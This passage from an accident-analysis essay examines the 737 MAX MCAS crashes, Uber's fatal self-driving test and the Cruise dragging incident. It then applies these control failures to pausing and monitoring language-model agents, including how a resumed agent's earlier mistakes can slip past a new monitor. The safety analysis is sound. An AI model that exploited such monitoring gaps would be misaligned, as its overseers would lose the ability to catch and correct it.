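The pilots could stop or reverse each correction with the stabiliser trim switches on their control wheels. But using the switches reset MCAS, and if the sensor's angle reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully undo each correction. If a pilot undid only part of it, the aircraft was left slightly more nose-down than before, and MCAS could then add another correction. Pulling back on the control column normally prevents a 737's stabiliser from moving the other way, but it didn't stop MCAS because Boeing had suspended this protection while MCAS was active.

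The first time the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps, then retracted them again three minutes later. Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS activated 21 times, and the captain countered it each time. He then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much he had been using the trim switches. The table shows the last minute of the flight. Lower trim values mean the stabiliser is pushing the nose further down. The value was 5.4 at the start.

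| Time (UTC) | Movement of the stabiliser | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | MCAS, nose down for 8 s | 3.4 |
| 23:31:08 | First officer, nose up for 1 s | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS, nose down for 3 s, then first officer, nose up for 1 s | 2.9 |
| 23:31:19 | First officer, nose up for 4 s | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS, nose down for 8 s | 1.3 |
| 23:31:36 | First officer, nose up for 2 s | 1.3 |
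| 23:31:43 | MCAS, nose down for 4 s | 0.3 |
| 23:31:46 | First officer, nose up for 2 s | Not given |
| 23:31:53 | MCAS, nose down until the recording ended | Not given |

MCAS moved the stabiliser for more than 20 seconds of that minute, and the first officer moved it for 10. He was also pulling on the control column, at one point with a force of 93 pounds (about 42 kg), but by then the column could no longer overcome the stabiliser.

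### Why Boeing's analysis missed the danger

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. The original design let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where the limit was 2.5 degrees. According to KNKT, the simulator tests of a mistaken activation covered only the smaller movement. Engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected the flight crew to undo each movement.

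On that basis, Boeing rated the failure as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure didn't require a detailed analysis of how single faults spread through a system. KNKT concluded that such an analysis could have revealed the dependence on one sensor.

Boeing also assumed, following official guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. The captain responded to the first activation within two seconds by pulling on the column, but he didn't use the trim switches until MCAS had been running for ten seconds. His choice made sense given what he knew, because neither the manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS. A warning that the two sensors gave different readings should have appeared on every MAX, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional display. About 20% of airlines had bought the display, but Lion Air had not.

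Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. It took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. They then cut electric power to the stabiliser with two switches and moved it by hand for the rest of the flight. They also had a third pilot in the cockpit, who noticed that the aircraft was diving.

After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the stall warning or the loss of control over the stabiliser. The incomplete report led to the wrong repair. A mechanic flushed the tubes that measure air pressure, tested the system and released the aircraft with the faulty sensor still installed. The first crew had found a fallback that worked, but nobody told the second crew about it.

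### The second crash and the redesign

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another faulty sensor reading, killing 157 people. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's official *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) found that the probable cause was MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down because of the faulty reading, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

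This crew did cut electric power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. Once the power was back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The fallback that had saved the first Lion Air crew therefore worked only within a limited range of speeds.

Investigators disagree about why the sensor failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It objected that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence for this. It also called the report's criticism of missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all operators four months before the crash. If the NTSB is right about this, telling airlines about MCAS wasn't enough to prevent a second accident.

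Boeing changed the program so that it activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a wrong reading, and never makes a correction that pilots can't overcome by pulling on the column. Comparing the sensors makes a wrong correction less likely. The other two changes limit the damage if a wrong correction happens anyway, for example because ice affects both sensors in the same way.

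### Uber: one second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's sensors and software, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

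| Seconds before impact | What the software perceived | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle outside the car's path | The car drove on at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | The car drove on |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, which it expected to stay out of the car's path | The car drove on |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
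| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | The software recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | The same bicycle | The software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | | The safety driver turned the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, often a stationary one, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the designers had not programmed the software to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone consistently as a pedestrian.

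Once the software recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent sudden braking for hazards that didn't exist. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and searched for another path, and the driver could take over. But the software didn't alert her when the delay began.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

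A rough estimate from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would have helped little. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 m from the point of impact. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to only about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second. Immediate braking under that limit would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. The software also needed permission to brake hard in an unavoidable collision, and brakes that responded faster. The estimate ignores any lag in the brakes and the extra distance the woman would have walked while the car slowed.

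### Two brakes and no rule for choosing between them

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but both switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the car's brake module had no way to determine which command to follow if both companies' systems ordered it to brake. Disabling Volvo's system avoided the need for an arbitration mechanism between the two.

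Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's path and walking speed. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, because the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a crash dummy and found that the standard car either avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

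After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule for braking commands, so that both systems could stay on. The conflict that had led to the shutdown could therefore be solved, at least in the two companies' judgement.

### The driver as the last fallback

With Volvo's system off and Uber's braking restricted, the car depended on its safety driver in an emergency. She was streaming a video on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact, which was much less than even the fastest average takeover time in the driving studies described earlier. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to react, enough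 to prevent the crash.

The investigators named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. The car had a camera pointed at the driver, but Uber made little use of such tools to supervise its drivers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and people become worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer.

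According to Dobbe, Leveson sees operator error as a product of the operator's work environment. This doesn't excuse the driver for watching a video, but replacing the driver would have left the next one with the same monotonous job. Uber instead put a second person in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

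Uber also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and to include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. That simulation covered only the accident that prompted the changes, so it doesn't show how the software would handle other unexpected situations. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result may not hold at the 45 mph allowed before the crash.

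### Cruise: leaving a safe state to reach another

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The taxi braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

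According to Cruise's recall notice to NHTSA, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision. It therefore tried to move out of traffic, which is often sensible after a minor side collision. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that one of the car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software had briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them after the impact.

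Engineers call the intended result of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Arizona defines this, in a passage quoted by the NTSB, as a "reasonably safe state", such as a complete stop, that a driverless car reaches after a failure. The taxi had already stopped when it began the manoeuvre, so staying where it was would have been safer. A human driver who had felt the impact would probably have got out to see what had happened.

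Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay where they stopped after a collision like this one. The drawback is that a stationary car can block traffic, including ambulances. Staying put makes sense if the car can't detect whether someone is underneath, but on a motorway pulling over may still be safer.

Stopping the fleet took much longer than stopping one car. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, 22 days after the accident, and the company stopped its driverless operations nationwide two days later. A law firm hired by Cruise found that company staff knew about the dragging by the morning after the accident but didn't clearly tell officials. Like the taxi's software, regulators therefore lacked an essential fact when deciding whether driving should continue.

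### Halting software agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused a long-running agent and later restored it under new monitoring. This is the company's account of its own system, so it is weaker evidence than a report by an outside investigator with access to the recordings. The sequence resembles Uber's return to the road, where the company also halted its system, changed the monitor, and then let the system run again.

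Restoring an agent requires more evidence than pausing it. The operator has to test the new monitor like any other changed gate, first on the old record and then in a closed loop. A long-running agent may also have left notes, files or half-finished changes from before the pause. If it resumes from them, it may carry forward the original mistake, and the new monitor may miss it because the mistake was made before the monitor started running.

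In a second case, involving Australia's Medicare health insurance system, the access took place in June 2026 and was discovered in August, and the government learned of it in September. The access therefore went undiscovered for at least 32 days (30 June to 1 August). An agent that took one action a minute would take about 46,000 actions in that time. Whether a stop button works in a second or an hour makes little difference during such a delay, because nobody knows there is a problem.

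Late discovery also makes repair harder. Halting a system doesn't undo the disclosure of information that people have already seen. The operator can still identify the records involved and warn the people affected, but only if it has kept the logs needed to do so. A log that deletes entries after 30 days would have lost everything from June by the start of August. Any delay between discovering the incident and reporting it to the government also matters, because officials can't warn the public or check related systems until they know about it.

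### Sorting the errors

Leveson's categories show that the same kind of error can have very different causes.

| Case | Controller | Control error | What the controller lacked or got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | MCAS | Wrong action, repeated for too long | It relied on a false angle reading |
| Lion Air 610 | First officer | Stopped trimming too soon | Nobody had told him how much trim he needed |
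| Uber | Driving software | Acted too late and never braked hard | It didn't predict that the woman would cross |
| Uber | Safety driver | Missing action until the last moment | She was watching a video |
| Cruise | Driving software | Wrong action | It mistook the impact for a side collision |
| Medicare | People responsible for the response | Late action | They didn't know about the access |

OpenAI's pause isn't in the table because a pause is an intervention, and calling it an error would require evidence that it was unnecessary, late or too short.

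The categories leave some room for judgement. Uber's one-second delay is a timing error if the analyst looks only at the moment of braking. But the software also had a rule against braking hard when a collision was unavoidable, so it wouldn't have braked hard even without the delay, which makes the failure a missing action. An investigator who recorded only the timing error might remove the delay and leave the rule in place.

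Reducing one of these errors can also increase another, as with misses and false blocks. Uber delayed braking to avoid wrong actions, which made late and missing actions more likely. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre was meant to prevent a car from standing in traffic too long.

In most of these accidents, a person and a program shared control without exchanging the information each had. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet fully cover such mixed controllers. This gap is serious because many offices also use language-model agents under mixed control.

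### Mechanisms and rates

A single well-documented accident can disprove an assumption, however rare such accidents are. Boeing assumed that pilots would fully undo each MCAS correction, and one flight recording showed that trained pilots might not. The Cruise accident showed that pulling over can be more dangerous than staying still.

Developers can use these mechanisms to design tests for other systems. They could feed an agent's monitor a plausible but false reading, reset the monitor, and check whether it repeats a harmful correction. They could also hand a half-finished task to a person without an explanation, as the Lion Air captain did, and see whether that person can finish it safely. These tests would show whether a language-model agent has the same weaknesses, which developers can't infer from an aircraft crash.

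Accident reports are a poor guide to how often a mechanism fails, because investigators rarely examine the times it worked. Investigators examined the first Lion Air crew's successful recovery only because the next flight crashed. If the mechanic had replaced the sensor that night, the recovery might have been recorded only as an incomplete entry in a maintenance log.

To estimate a rate, investigators also need to know how much the system was used. Boeing's records contained 25 false or unexplained stall warnings around take-off, mostly caused by faulty angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. That is about one in ten million hours, roughly the limit that KNKT gives for a sensor whose failure would be hazardous, so Boeing had a reason to use both sensors before anyone had died. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, including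 25 in which another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Investigators can't tell from those figures whether the car's braking was too cautious unless they also know the distance driven or how often it braked needlessly.

Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. If such collisions occur independently, the chance of at least one over that distance is about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one. A single accident is therefore compatible with either rate.
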